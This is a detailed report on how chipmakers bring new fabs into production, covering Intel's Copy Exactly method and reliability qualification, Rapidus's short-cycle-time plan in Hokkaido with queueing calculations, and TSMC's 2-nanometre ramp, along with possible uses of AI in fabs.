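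The evidence needed for a proposed change depended on its risk. Measurements on the production line were enough for a low-risk change. A change that might lower yield needed data from finished wafers, and one that might shorten a chip's life needed reliability tests as well. Some proposals also needed a trial on production wafers, which usually lasted about 30 days.

Fong followed one small proposal through this system. Some furnaces had a rack that could hold the next batch of wafers while the first was still inside, and engineers wanted to use it. Intel had used such racks in two earlier generations, but a member of the control board asked for proof that wafers did not collect extra particles there. Nobody could find that proof, so the engineers ran an experiment. Someone then asked whether heat from the furnace might grow oxide on the waiting wafers, so they ran another. Both results were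 reassuring.

### Whether copying freezes improvement

*The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) reports that most of Intel's competitors knew about Copy Exactly and rejected it, preferring to keep improving the process during the ramp. An executive at an equipment supplier complained that Intel used some of the oldest equipment in the business, because a production fab had to buy whatever the development fab had used.

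Terwiesch and Xu built a mathematical model to find out when a freeze pays. In simplified notation, it treats a fab's knowledge of its process as

K = K₀ + aL − bC,

where K₀ is what the staff know at the start, L is the effort they have put into learning and C is the amount of change they have made. The numbers a and b say how quickly they learn and how much each change disrupts what they know. Yield rises with K, by less and less as it nears 100 percent. Changes lower the cost of production, but each one makes part of the staff's knowledge out of date.

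In the model, the most profitable policy is to change the process from the beginning if the fab starts with plenty of knowledge, and to change nothing at first and focus on learning if it starts with little. Freezing the process is also more profitable if the process is hard to learn and sensitive to small changes, if demand grows steeply, or if the product will sell only for a short time. A new leading-edge fab usually meets most of these conditions. The Intel Foundation helped pay for the study, but the reasoning is easy to follow and doesn't depend on Intel's data. The model covers a single fab, so it leaves out one advantage of copying, which is that a fix found in one fab works in every fab running the identical process.

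Intel replied that it did not stop improvements but introduced them in the development and production fabs together, normally within a week of each other. Once a production fab had high yield and volume, its engineers could lead in proposing changes. Intel also never meant the method for process development, where engineers have to experiment. The reply answers the objection fairly well for recipes, though approvals take time. It is less convincing for tools, because engineers have to prove a supplier's better model in the development fab before any other fab can buy it. But a company that already knows its tool list can order early and draw the pipework before the tools arrive, which probably saves more time than a slightly better etcher would.

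### Process and product qualification

A fab that matches on all four levels still has to prove that its chips will last. Process qualification checks whether the transistors, insulation and wiring meet their specification and how long they are expected to last. Product qualification does the same for one particular chip in its package. A company can reuse most of a process qualification for many products, but each new product needs at least some product qualification.

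The usual reference is JESD47, a standard from the industry body JEDEC. In its main life test, 77 chips from each of three production lots run at 125°C or more for 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. None of the 231 may fail. If 1 percent of all the chips would fail the test, the chance of picking 231 good ones would be 0.99²³¹, or about 10 percent. A test with no failures therefore gives 90 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of all the chips would fail.

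### Why the life test takes six weeks

Heat speeds up many of the reactions that wear out a chip. The usual estimate of the speed-up is the Arrhenius formula,

A = exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)],

where T₁ and T₂ are the chip's temperatures in use and in the test, in kelvins, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0000862 electronvolts per kelvin. E, the activation energy, says how strongly the reaction depends on temperature, and 0.7 electronvolts is a common assumption. For a chip that normally runs at 55°C, the formula gives these results:

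| Test temperature | Speed-up | Time to simulate almost nine years of use |
|---|---|---|
| 125°C | 78 times | 1,000 hours |
| 150°C | 259 times | 300 hours |
| 175°C | 756 times | 103 hours |

Testing at 175°C would apparently save more than five weeks, but heat speeds up different kinds of damage at different rates. Suppose a chip's package has a weakness with an activation energy of 1.4 electronvolts that would make it fail after 9,000 hours at 125°C. The chip would easily pass the normal test. At 175°C it would fail after 95 hours, just before the shorter test ended, although in use at 55°C it would last more than 6,000 years. Engineers would then spend months fixing a fault that would never affect customers. Very hot chips also leak more current, which heats them further, and the plastic around them softens.

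The formula can also overstate how demanding the standard test is. For a chip that runs at 85°C, as a busy processor might, 1,000 hours at 125°C simulates only about 13 months of use. Engineers make up much of the difference by raising the voltage. If an extra 0.2 volts made a chip age 7.4 times faster, the same test would cover about eight years. But too much voltage, like too much heat, causes damage that would not occur in normal use.

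Testing more chips helps catch random defects, which some chips in a large sample will show early, but it doesn't replace the missing time either. If every chip wears out after six years, a test that simulates three will miss the problem no matter how many chips are tested. Engineers can shorten the wait for gradual changes, such as a transistor getting weaker, by measuring the drift after a week or two and extrapolating. That works badly for failures that come without warning, such as a break in the insulation.

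### Testing in parallel with production

A company can run the other qualification tests at the same time, on other chips. The table shows typical conditions.

| Test | Conditions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Operating life | 125°C, powered | 42 days |
| Hot storage | 150°C, unpowered | 42 days |
| Temperature cycling | 700 cycles between −55 and 125°C | About 15 days |
| Humidity | 130°C, 85 percent relative humidity, powered | 4 days |
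| Static electricity | Repeated discharges | About a day |

Running these tests in parallel takes six weeks instead of the nearly 15 they would take one after another. Engineers also begin testing individual transistors and wires long before a complete chip exists. They often run these early tests at much higher temperatures, because a bare test structure has no package to soften.

The six-week life test need not delay the opening. Suppose three test lots enter the line a week apart, and each needs 13 weeks of processing, two weeks of packaging and six weeks of life testing. The last lot finishes testing in week 23. If the company starts customers' wafers in week 10, they also come out in week 23, when the test results arrive. This puts 13 weeks of production at risk, which is reasonable if the same process has already passed elsewhere.

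A failure causes a much longer delay. Engineers have to find the cause, change the process, make new wafers and test again, which takes at least another 21 weeks for a single lot even if they find the cause immediately. So the life test adds little to a fab's schedule if the process is proven, but it can add five months or more if the process is new. Copying helps mainly by making failure less likely. It also shortened customers' own checks, because many accepted that chips from a second Intel fab were the same as those from the first.

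### Recent transfers in Ireland and Arizona

Intel's recent fabs have taken four years or more.

| Fab | Process | Construction start | First tools | Volume production | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 34, Leixlip, Ireland | Intel 4 | 2019 | January 2022 | September 2023 | 45-56 months |
| Fab 52, Chandler, Arizona | 18A | September 2021 | – | October-December 2025 | 49-51 months |
| Fab 62, Chandler, Arizona | – | September 2021 | By October 2026 | Planned by late 2028 | About 7 years (planned) |

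Intel (2023) announced volume production in Leixlip on 29 September 2023, 20 months after the fab's first tools arrived. That was far longer than the 12 months TSMC took in Kumamoto and almost as long as TSMC took at its first fab in Arizona. Intel had an experienced workforce in Leixlip, but Intel 4 was its first process to use EUV scanners and was still new in Oregon. The most likely explanation is that production had to wait for the process to mature as well as for the tools. In July, Intel (2026) announced a €5 billion programme to make more chips in Leixlip on Intel 3, an improved version of Intel 4. The programme mostly involves putting new tools into existing cleanrooms, which is a quicker way to add capacity.

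When Intel broke ground on Fab 52, it said the fab would be running in 2024. The first 18A wafers entered the line by March 2025, and Chamber Business News' *Intel unveils Panther Lake architecture, showcases Arizona's Fab 52* (2025) reported in October that production was increasing. All About Industries' *Intel's Fab 52 in Arizona Starts 18A Mass Production* reported that Intel ran trial production in Oregon before moving the ramp to Arizona. The Arizona Technology Council reported that both sites were increasing output of 18A products at the same time, so the two stages overlapped.

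Copy Exactly applies to fabs that run the same process, so Intel can change the building for each new generation. heise's *Manufacturing process 18A* reports that Fab 52 has a higher ceiling and stronger floors and cranes than Fab 42 next door, because it has to hold ASML's larger High-NA scanners. Crews were still assembling machines a few metres from tools that were exposing wafers.

18A reached its second fab quickly, but it was not yet a good process. Lip-Bu Tan said its yield was terrible when he became Intel's chief executive in March 2025, according to 凤凰网's *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70% 符合全新制程爬坡阶段预期* (2026). *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the yield had reached 70 percent by November 2026. Tan did not say whether the 70 percent included all working chips or only those good enough to sell at full price.

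Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* relayed an analysts' report from July 2026 that yield no longer varied much from one wafer to the next. The same report put capacity at around 30,000 wafers a month across Oregon and Arizona. Copying should produce consistent wafers, but their yield can still be mediocre. Most of the improvement in 18A had to come from fixing the process itself, and matched fabs meant Intel could apply each fix in both.

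Little of this matters when a company is in no hurry, as Fab 62 shows. Intel broke ground on it the same day as Fab 52. Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona* reported in October 2026 that the shell had been finished for some time and that Intel was only now installing production tools. Fab 62 is next to the nearly identical Fab 52, which has a trained workforce, but its planned lead time is still about three years longer than Fab 52's.

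### The 10-nanometre failure

Intel planned to bring its 10-nanometre process into volume production in 2016 but didn't do so until 2019. The delay came from problems with the process itself, not from transferring it between fabs. Patel and Koch (2024), in *Clash of the Foundries*, blame Intel's decision not to use EUV scanners and its switch to cobalt wiring before the tools for it were ready, despite a warning from the supplier Applied Materials. Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, gave a similar account in 2018. Without EUV, some layers needed four or more rounds of patterning, and each round added defects.

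Copy Exactly could not help because Intel had no good process to copy, and a perfect transfer would only have given a second fab the same low yield. Something similar happened on a smaller scale with 18A, the first process to combine a new kind of transistor with power wiring on the back of the wafer. TechNews' *英特爾承認太快推 Intel 18A 超出能力範圍，但 Intel 14A 因此得益進度順利* (2026) reported that David Zinsner, Intel's finance chief, partly blamed 18A's delay on attempting too big a step. He said Intel now settles a chip's performance first and then improves yield month by month, which is close to the order Terwiesch and Xu recommend for a poorly understood process.

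### TSMC's later transfers

TSMC also copies its processes, though it has published much less about how. It usually develops a process in Hsinchu and brings it into volume production at a lead fab in Taiwan, then sends recipes, tools and experienced staff to its fabs abroad. The main difference from Intel is that TSMC waits longer before moving a process. Its 4-nanometre process had been in volume production in Taiwan for more than two years before its first Arizona fab opened, whereas Intel moved 18A to Arizona while yield in Oregon was still poor.

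TSMC waits for a process to mature before moving it to a foreign fab, which helps to explain why it usually needs only a year to go from first tools to production. But this also means that customers wait years to get the newest chips from a foreign fab. Within Taiwan, TSMC works more like Intel and has started its 2-nanometre process at two sites at nearly the same time.

So a transfer takes a year or less if the process is mature, and closer to two if engineers are still developing it. Better copying cannot remove much of that difference.

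### What AI could add

The simplest and most certain gain would come from finding old papers faster. Fong thought that a search of Intel's archives might have turned up the old particle test for the furnace racks and saved a week. In 1997 engineers got old papers mainly by asking colleagues who had copies. A language model with access to every change proposal could find the relevant ones in seconds and draft most of a new one. Saving a week on one change matters little, but these groups handled dozens of papers every week during a ramp.

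AI could also look for mismatches between fabs. Tools already record thousands of readings, and software can compare them all, but so many comparisons produce false alarms. If engineers compare 10,000 variables and flag any difference with less than a 5 percent probability of arising by chance, they will get about 500 warnings from two fabs that match perfectly. A 0.1 percent threshold would reduce that to about 10, but it may miss a small real difference. A useful system would have to identify which differences could physically cause the fault. It would also need data that no sensor records, such as the length of a hose. Cameras or laser scans of each installed tool could supply some of that data.

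Intel already uses AI for the next step, tracing yield loss to its cause. *Transforming Manufacturing Yield Analysis with AI* (Kalvari, Lotan and colleagues) describes software that sorts failures on wafers into recognisable patterns, so that an engineer in one fab can use what colleagues learned in another. ISES (2025), an industry conference organiser, summarises an Intel talk about a broader system for 18A that combines digital twins with live fab data. Neither source gives a saving in weeks or months.

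Unwritten skill is harder to transfer. In a laboratory experiment, *Tacit knowledge transfer and spillover learning in ramp-ups* (2019) found that people carried learning from one production ramp to the next, and examined how watching and imitating others affected this. TSMC relied on watching and imitating when it sent its Arizona recruits to train in Taiwan. Video and tool records could preserve some of what experienced technicians do, including habits they would never think to mention. For example, if chambers cleaned by one technician produced fewer particles, software could detect the pattern and engineers could then watch how that person works. They would still have to test whether the habit was the cause.

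That test needs real wafers, which limits how much time AI can save. A short experiment on a few steps takes days, while one that needs finished chips takes months. Since Intel's fabs already matched each other from the first test wafer in the 1990s, AI would probably save weeks rather than months in a transfer between two of them. It could save more for a company that gets its process from someone else and cannot copy the original fab's tools or borrow its staff for long.

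## Rapidus in Hokkaido: shortening the time a wafer spends in the fab

Eight large Japanese companies founded Rapidus in August 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips. The company had no process of its own and no older fab to copy, so it licensed a process that IBM had announced in 2021. Rapidus is trying to bring that process into production at IIM-1, a new fab in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido. It also promises to finish wafers in less than half the usual time, which makes it the best current case for studying how much of a fab's slowness comes from wafers waiting in line.

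### From a new company to a pilot line

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Rapidus and IBM sign a partnership | Done |
| 1 September 2023 | Construction starts | Done |
| 2024 | Crews finish the cleanroom | Done |
| December 2024 | The first EUV scanner arrives | Done |
| 1 April 2025 | The scanner exposes its first wafer, and the pilot line starts that month | Done |
| 10 July 2025 | Engineers measure working 2-nanometre transistors | Done |
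| Summer 2026 | Working memory cells | Reportedly missed |
| Late 2026 | First test chips designed by customers | Planned |
| October 2027 to March 2028 | Volume production of standard chips | Planned |
| April 2028 to March 2029, or later | Volume production of high-performance AI chips | Planned |

The building went up quickly. The scanner arrived 15 months after groundbreaking, while the first tools at TSMC's fabs in Arizona and Kumamoto arrived after 20. ServeTheHome's *Rapidus Starts 2nm Gate All Around Prototype Production at IIM-1* reported that more than 200 machines were running by the time Rapidus made its first transistors.

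Getting the manufacturing process ready has taken much longer. Even if Rapidus meets its target, it will reach volume production 34 to 39 months after the scanner arrived, about three times as long as TSMC usually needs after moving in tools. IBM had developed the process at a research centre in Albany, New York, and had no production fab that Rapidus could copy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, Rapidus sent more than 150 engineers to Albany, and about 80 of them later returned to Chitose to transfer the process and tune it for production.

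The transistors of July 2025 were an early step towards making SRAM, the fast memory inside every processor. Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025) noted that chief executive Atsuyoshi Koike did not say how many of the prototypes worked. An SRAM cell usually has six transistors that must match each other closely, and a processor has hundreds of millions of cells. In November 2026, 金融界's *日本2nm，悬了！* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Rapidus had not yet made a working cell. It needed one by the summer to stay on schedule, so it was at least months behind.

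Rapidus replied that it still aimed to start production in the second half of its 2027 financial year, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). Three weeks later it kept that date only for standard chips, for uses such as cars and robots. These chips will probably come in limited volumes, according to a Nikkei report summarised in Faisal's *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (2026). The AI chips that most large customers want have to wait for a more complex process design kit, the set of rules and models that engineers need to design a chip for a particular process. Rapidus expects to deliver that kit around 2028.

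Rapidus attributed the delay to customers' growing technical demands, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026). This is the most flattering explanation available, though it may be true. The missing memory cells would have made the old schedule hard to keep anyway. The planned lead time is 49 to 54 months if volume production means the standard chips, and longer if it means the chips that will fill the fab.

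### Cycle time and days per mask layer

Cycle time is the time a wafer takes to pass through the whole fab. It has two parts:

cycle time = raw process time + waiting.

Raw process time covers the steps themselves, including loading and unloading. Waiting covers everything else, such as queues for busy tools, broken tools, and carriers sitting on a shelf until a vehicle comes. Semiconductor Engineering describes waiting as the largest contributor to cycle time. Good fabs commonly aim for a cycle time of two to three times the raw process time, so an ordinary wafer spends half to two thirds of its time in the fab waiting.

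Newer processes have more layers, so total cycle time is a poor way to compare how well fabs are run. Engineers therefore divide it by the number of mask layers, the number of times a lithography tool prints a pattern on the wafer. Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that fabs averaged 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer and that the best reached 0.8. At the time, a 28-nanometre chip had 40 to 50 layers, and a 7-nanometre chip was expected to have 80 to 85.

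Those figures date from before EUV scanners entered volume production. One EUV exposure can replace several exposures on older scanners, and an ASML executive expected this to cut a wafer's time in the fab by at least a month at 7 nanometres. ASML sells the scanners, but the reasoning is sound, since each avoided exposure also eliminates the etching, cleaning and queueing that go with it.

Rapidus compares itself with a typical cycle time of 120 days. If a 2-nanometre process has 100 mask layers, a round number chosen for illustration, that is 1.2 days per layer, in the middle of Leachman's range. The best fabs, at 0.8 days per layer, would take 80 days. Rapidus's target of 50 days would mean half a day per layer. That would save 70 days compared with the typical cycle time, but only 30 days for customers who already buy from one of the best fabs.

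### Little's law

A simple rule connects cycle time with the number of wafers in a fab. Little's law, from the mathematics of queues, states that

wafers in the fab = wafers started per month × cycle time in months.

Rapidus plans to start about 6,000 wafers a month at first and 25,000 a month within a year. By Little's law, a fab that starts 25,000 wafers a month with a cycle time of 120 days, or four months, would hold 100,000 wafers. With a cycle time of 50 days, it would hold about 42,000. The law applies to long-run averages in a fab that finishes as many wafers as it starts, regardless of the order in which the tools process them.

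Shortening the time a wafer spends in the fab limits how many wafers a fault can affect. If a tool near the start of the line develops a fault that only shows up when the finished chips are tested, every wafer processed by that tool since the fault began is suspect. That could be nearly four months of production in the slow fab and less than two in the fast one.

Fewer unfinished wafers also tie up less money, though the saving is smaller than one might expect. Futurum's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* puts the price of an advanced wafer at $20,000 to $30,000. If an unfinished wafer has cost $10,000 on average, holding 58,000 fewer of them frees about $580 million. At an 8 percent cost of capital, that saves $47 million a year.

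### Why speed costs idle capacity

Lots (groups of wafers that move through the fab together) arrive at a tool irregularly, because upstream tools break down, need cleaning or send several lots at once. A lightly used tool soon clears a backlog, but a tool that is busy 90 percent of the time has only a tenth of its hours free for catching up, so a backlog lasts much longer and more lots join it.

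The standard approximation for one tool, with random arrivals and random processing times, is

average wait = t × u/(1 − u),

where t is the average processing time and u is the tool's utilisation, the share of time it is busy.

| Utilisation | Average wait, in processing times | Wait plus processing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 | 2 |
| 70 percent | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 80 percent | 4 | 5 |
| 90 percent | 9 | 10 |
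| 95 percent | 19 | 20 |

Running the tool at 70 percent of capacity instead of 90 cuts the total time a wafer spends there by two thirds. But the tool then processes 22 percent fewer wafers, so the fab needs 29 percent more tools to keep the same output.

Suppose a fab that starts 25,000 wafers a month has $15 billion of tools. Adding 29 percent more tools costs $4.3 billion. At 8 percent, the cost of capital is about $340 million a year, and depreciation adds $860 million a year if the tools last five years. Together these come to roughly $4,000 per wafer. The $47 million saved on unfinished wafers offsets very little of that. Either customers have to pay extra for speed, or the company has to earn the money back some other way, such as by reaching a good yield sooner.

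This calculation overstates the spare capacity needed to shorten waits, because real fabs have several copies of most tools. When ten identical tools share one queue, each lot can go to whichever is free first. A common approximation then gives an average wait of about 0.7 processing times at 90 percent utilisation, instead of 9 for a single tool. Large fabs can therefore keep their tools busy and still hold cycle time to two or three times the raw process time. They also need spare capacity only at the tools where queues form.

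Rapidus's IIM-1 fab had a little over 200 machines in 2025, a tenth of the number in a large fab, so it must have had only one or two of many types. One breakdown can then stop every wafer that needs that type of machine. This helps explain why, as Semiconductor Engineering reports, cycle times are longest when a process is new and fall as it matures, even though a new fab's machines are far from fully loaded.

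### Batch and single-wafer processing

Most tools in a modern fab process wafers one at a time, but some work in batches. A furnace for growing oxide or depositing a film may hold 100 wafers or more and run for several hours, which keeps the cost per wafer low but makes the step slow for each wafer.

In a made-up example, lots of 25 wafers arrive every two hours at a furnace that takes four lots at a time and runs for six hours. The first lot waits six hours for the batch to fill, the second four, the third two and the last none, so the average wait is three hours. Including the run, the average lot spends nine hours at the furnace. All four lots then reach the next tool together and queue again.

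A single-wafer tool for the same film might have four chambers and take 20 minutes per wafer. It would process a lot of 25 wafers in seven rounds, which takes 2 hours and 20 minutes. That is a quarter of the time, but the tool handles only about 11 wafers an hour, while 12.5 arrive, so the fab has to buy two tools to replace one furnace.

Smaller lots save more time because each wafer on a single-wafer tool waits for the rest of its lot. A lot of 13 needs only four rounds, or 80 minutes. Smaller lots don't shorten the wait at a furnace that still needs 100 wafers, so the two measures work best together.

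The drawback of smaller lots is that they require more vehicle trips. If 25,000 wafers a month travel in lots of 25 and each of 1,000 steps needs one trip, vehicles make about 33,000 trips a day. With lots of 13, they make about 64,000. On an ordinary fab's ceiling rails, one stopped vehicle holds up those behind it. *Up and Running with Rapidus* (Koike, 2025) shows a grid instead, modelled on automated warehouses, in which a carrier can go around an obstacle.

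Single-wafer tools also let engineers test more settings. To try three values each of temperature, pressure and gas flow, they have to test 27 combinations. A furnace gives all the wafers in a six-hour run the same treatment, so this takes 27 runs, or almost a week. The four-chamber tool in the example needs under two and a half hours. *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ishimaru, 2024) presents this as the starting point of Rapidus's approach and expects about 100 times as much data. This speeds up testing of a single step, but to learn how a setting affects the finished chip, engineers still have to wait for the wafer to pass through the rest of the fab.

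### The 2000 simulation and the Trecenti fab

The idea is much older than Rapidus. In 2000 Koike published a simulation of a fab for 300-millimetre wafers, which were then new. Ishimaru, a senior Rapidus executive, gives its results:

| Fab | Wafers per lot | Cut in cycle time |
|---|---|---|
| Batch and single-wafer tools | 25 | – |
| Single-wafer tools only | 25 | 40 percent |
| Single-wafer tools only | 13 | 60 percent |

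Rapidus's own targets come from what Koike's slides label "in-house research data".

| | Standard lots | Hot lots |
|---|---|---|
| Batch and single-wafer tools | 120 days | 50 days |
| Single-wafer tools only (target) | 50 days | 15 days |

A hot lot is a group of wafers that gets priority at every tool. Press reports, including *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025), usually quote the 120, 50 and 15 days but omit the time for a hot lot on an ordinary line, which is also 50 days. An ordinary fab can therefore already give priority customers the speed that Rapidus is offering to everyone.

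A 60 percent cut from 120 days gives 48 days, close to Rapidus's 50-day target for standard lots. The target therefore fits the old simulation only if Rapidus also uses small lots. With lots of 25, the simulation would give 72 days. It also modelled chips with far fewer steps than a 2-nanometre process, and Ishimaru's summary does not give the utilisation of the tools. If the simulated fab had plenty of spare capacity, its speed would have little to do with single-wafer tools.

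Koike tested the idea in a working fab as head of Trecenti Technologies, a joint venture of Hitachi and the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC. In 2001 Trecenti opened one of the world's first 300-millimetre fabs, in Japan, and used single-wafer tools throughout. Its engineers later reported a drastic cut in cycle time, with high yield and reliable chips.

Trecenti was less successful as a business. It opened during a deep slump in the chip industry, UMC sold its share to Hitachi within about two years, and the fab eventually became part of Renesas, which makes chips for cars and industry. The slump makes it an unfair test of whether customers will pay for speed. But other chipmakers had two decades to copy the method and adopted only part of it. They moved many cleaning and heating steps to single-wafer tools and kept batch furnaces for long steps where the saving per wafer was large. This suggests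 that the last few batch tools save more money than their delay costs, at least for companies that sell chips in very large numbers.

### Speed against cost at Rapidus

Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* lists the drawbacks of processing every wafer singly: some tools have lower throughput, the equipment is more complex and expensive, and moving wafers individually adds work. It also warns that cycle times could get longer. This can happen if Rapidus buys too few tools, because slower tools need higher utilisation to produce the same output, which lengthens queues. In the furnace example, the queue would grow indefinitely if the fab bought one single-wafer tool instead of two.

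Whether Rapidus meets its 50-day target therefore depends on how full its fab is. The fab should have spare capacity at first. No customer had signed a volume agreement by July 2026, although Koike said that more than 60 companies were in talks. The cost per wafer will fall only if Rapidus fills its planned capacity of 25,000 wafers a month, and queues will grow as the fab fills. Rapidus could report excellent cycle times in 2028 just because the fab was half empty, so a fairer test would be whether it achieves 50 days at 85 or 90 percent utilisation.

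Some customers would probably pay to get their wafers sooner. A start-up with one AI chip may run out of money while it waits four months to learn whether its design works, and a large company can lose sales if a corrected chip arrives 70 days late. A maker of phone chips that orders the same design for two years cares much less about speed because it can order earlier. Rapidus is therefore aiming at the right customers, but its high-performance design kit is delayed, so the AI companies among them cannot yet use the fab for their most demanding chips.

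### What AI dispatching could save

Dispatching means deciding which lot a tool should process next. Fabs have used dispatching software for decades, mostly with rules such as taking the lot furthest behind schedule. An AI system could look further ahead. It might hold a tool for ten minutes because a more urgent lot is about to arrive, or start maintenance just before a quiet period. Koike's slides show an "AI Mfg Management System" that controls the transport grid, but give no measured saving.

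Changing the order of lots does not by itself shorten the average wait if all lots need about the same time on a tool, because every lot that moves up pushes others back. The table shows this for a single tool that is busy 90 percent of the time, with waits again given as multiples of the processing time.

| Share of lots with priority | Wait with priority | Wait without priority | Average wait |
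|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 5 percent | 0.9 | 9.4 | 9.0 |
| 20 percent | 1.1 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| 50 percent | 1.6 | 16.4 | 9.0 |

To shorten the average, the software has to make arrivals more regular or waste less of the tools' time. It can group lots that use the same recipe, so that a tool changes its settings less often. It can keep a furnace from starting half full when another lot is five minutes away, or send lots to different tools before a queue forms. Better predictions would also allow smaller gaps in the schedule, which cautious schedulers leave to be sure of meeting time limits between steps. For example, some surfaces begin to oxidise after cleaning, so the next step has to follow within a few hours.

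If a hot lot on an ordinary line takes 50 days, as Rapidus says, then raw process time is at most 50 days, and a standard lot that takes 120 days spends at least 70 of them waiting. Software that removed a fifth of those 70 days would cut cycle time to 106 days. Removing half would cut it to 85, close to what the best fabs of Leachman's day would have needed for 100 layers. A fifth seems realistic for a fab with simple rules, but half would be remarkable, because much of the waiting comes from breakdowns and high utilisation, which scheduling can't remove.

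Even perfect dispatching would leave the 50 days of processing, so Rapidus cannot reach its 15-day target for hot lots with software alone and has to shorten processing too. On its own line, Rapidus is targeting 50 days for standard lots, of which at most 15 would be processing, so removing a fifth of the waiting would save about a week.

A fab could also use better dispatching to make more wafers instead of finishing each one sooner. If wafers arrive at the tools more regularly, the fab can run the tools at a higher utilisation for the same cycle time. When chips are scarce, most companies would presumably choose the extra wafers.

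### How close a hot lot comes to the minimum

In the priority table, a hot lot still waits almost one processing time at each tool, because the tool has to finish the lot it is working on. To avoid this wait, fabs sometimes reserve tools in advance and leave them idle until the hot lot arrives. If tools stand idle for half an hour at each of 1,000 steps, the fab loses 500 hours of tool time for one lot. That is less than 0.04 percent of a month's capacity in a fab with 2,000 tools, but ten times that share in a fab with 200. A fab can handle a few lots this way with little loss of capacity, but it cannot do so for every lot, because its tools would be idle too much of the time.

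Lot size then determines most of the remaining time. Suppose each of 1,000 steps takes ten minutes for the first wafer, including transport and loading, and one minute for each additional wafer. These averages are invented, and real times vary widely, from less than a minute for a scanner to expose a wafer to hours to form some films.

| Wafers in the lot | Time per step | Total with no waiting |
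|---|---|---|
| 25 | 34 minutes | 24 days |
| 13 | 22 minutes | 15 days |
| 1 | 10 minutes | 7 days |

Leachman's example of a 25-wafer lot on a scanner is somewhat slower, taking up to 45 minutes before a robot can remove the lot. So 15 days is possible in principle, but only for a small lot that hardly ever waits. That is about twice the time a single wafer travelling alone would need. Chemistry and physics limit any further reduction. Atoms take time to diffuse, a film grown one atomic layer at a time needs hundreds of cycles, and a hot wafer has to cool before a robot can put it in a plastic carrier. Engineers can switch to faster process steps, but they then have to show that the chips are as good as before.

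Rapidus's first lot shows that the company still had much to do in 2025 to shorten its cycle time. The lot took 12 days, 18 hours and 44 minutes, according to Koike's slides. Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025* calls the schedule record-breaking, but the fab was almost empty, so the lot didn't have to queue behind others for tools. Its purpose was to measure transistors, which engineers can do after the first part of the process, before most of the wiring is added. If the lot went through half the steps, the full process would have taken more than 25 days at the same pace. Engineers on a new line also stop to check each step, so later lots should be faster. Rapidus has not published a cycle time for a complete 2-nanometre wafer.

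### What a shorter cycle does for the opening date

Cutting the time a wafer spends in the fab from 120 to 50 days brings forward the first finished wafers by 70 days. For a fab with a proven process, that is most of the direct gain. It is about the same as the two months McKinsey credits to AI scheduling of construction, and would be around 5 percent of Rapidus's planned lead time.

A shorter cycle saves more time if something fails. In the earlier example, a failed life test added at least 21 weeks, 13 of them for making new wafers. With a 50-day cycle, making the wafers would take about seven weeks, and the minimum delay would fall to about 15 weeks. A company with an unproven process has to repeat the full sequence several times before its yield is good enough to sell chips, and the shorter cycle saves up to 70 days each time.

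Rapidus has needed those repetitions and has not obviously been quick. Its line had been running for more than a year and a half when the reports of missing memory cells appeared. The fab might be further behind if it used batch tools, but there is no comparable fab to test this against. A faster line lets engineers learn sooner that a cell has failed, but they still have to work out why, and a company that has never made a leading-edge chip has less experience to draw on than TSMC or Samsung.

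## TSMC's 2-nanometre ramp: raising yield by repeated trials

Like Rapidus, TSMC had to master a new kind of transistor for its 2-nanometre chips, but by the autumn of 2026 it was selling them in large numbers. It had experienced builders, a research centre nearby and customers waiting, so it lost little time to the problems that slowed the fabs in Phoenix and Taylor. After the tools arrived, TSMC worked mostly on the process, especially its yield.

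### From research to volume production

TSMC makes chips on its 2-nanometre process, N2, at Fab 20 in Hsinchu, in northern Taiwan, and Fab 22 in Kaohsiung, in the south. Most of the dates up to 2024 come from a March 2025 TSMC press release, which SemiWiki reposted.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | TSMC starts planning the Hsinchu fab |
| June 2022 | TSMC starts planning the Kaohsiung fab |
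| October 2022 | Construction starts at both sites |
| March 2024 | Tool installation starts in Hsinchu |
| November 2024 | Tool installation starts in Kaohsiung |
| October-December 2025 | Volume production starts |
| April-June 2026 | N2 brings in 3 percent of wafer revenue |
| July-September 2026 | N2 brings in 8 percent of wafer revenue |

TSMC was still researching the process while it was buying land for the Hsinchu fab. Its engineers were studying materials and possible transistor structures, and a research building for N2 was unfinished, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC mulls another fab for 2nm and two fabs for advanced packaging*. About six years passed between the first plans for the fab and volume production, which fits the five to seven years Wei gives for a new process.

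In Kaohsiung, construction started only four months after planning. TSMC may not have originally intended that building for N2. Two months after construction began, TSMC (2022) named Hsinchu and Taichung as the sites for its 2-nanometre fabs. AnandTech's *TSMC 2nm Update* reports that Mark Liu later listed Kaohsiung too, when he was about to step down as chairman.

The lead time was 36 to 38 months, about half a year less than for TSMC's first Arizona fab and about half a year more than for the Kumamoto fab, which uses much older processes. The Hsinchu building was ready for tools after 17 months, so more than half of the lead time came afterwards.

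TSMC has said when volume production of the process began, but not when it began at each site. If both sites started in the same quarter, Hsinchu took 19 to 21 months from first tools to volume production and Kaohsiung took 11 to 13. Hsinchu's time is close to the 20 months that Intel needed in Leixlip, also with a new process, while Kaohsiung's is about the year that TSMC usually takes. When the first tools arrived in Kaohsiung, Taiwan News reported that production there was expected to start in the first half of 2026. By April 2026, TSMC was ramping up production at both sites.

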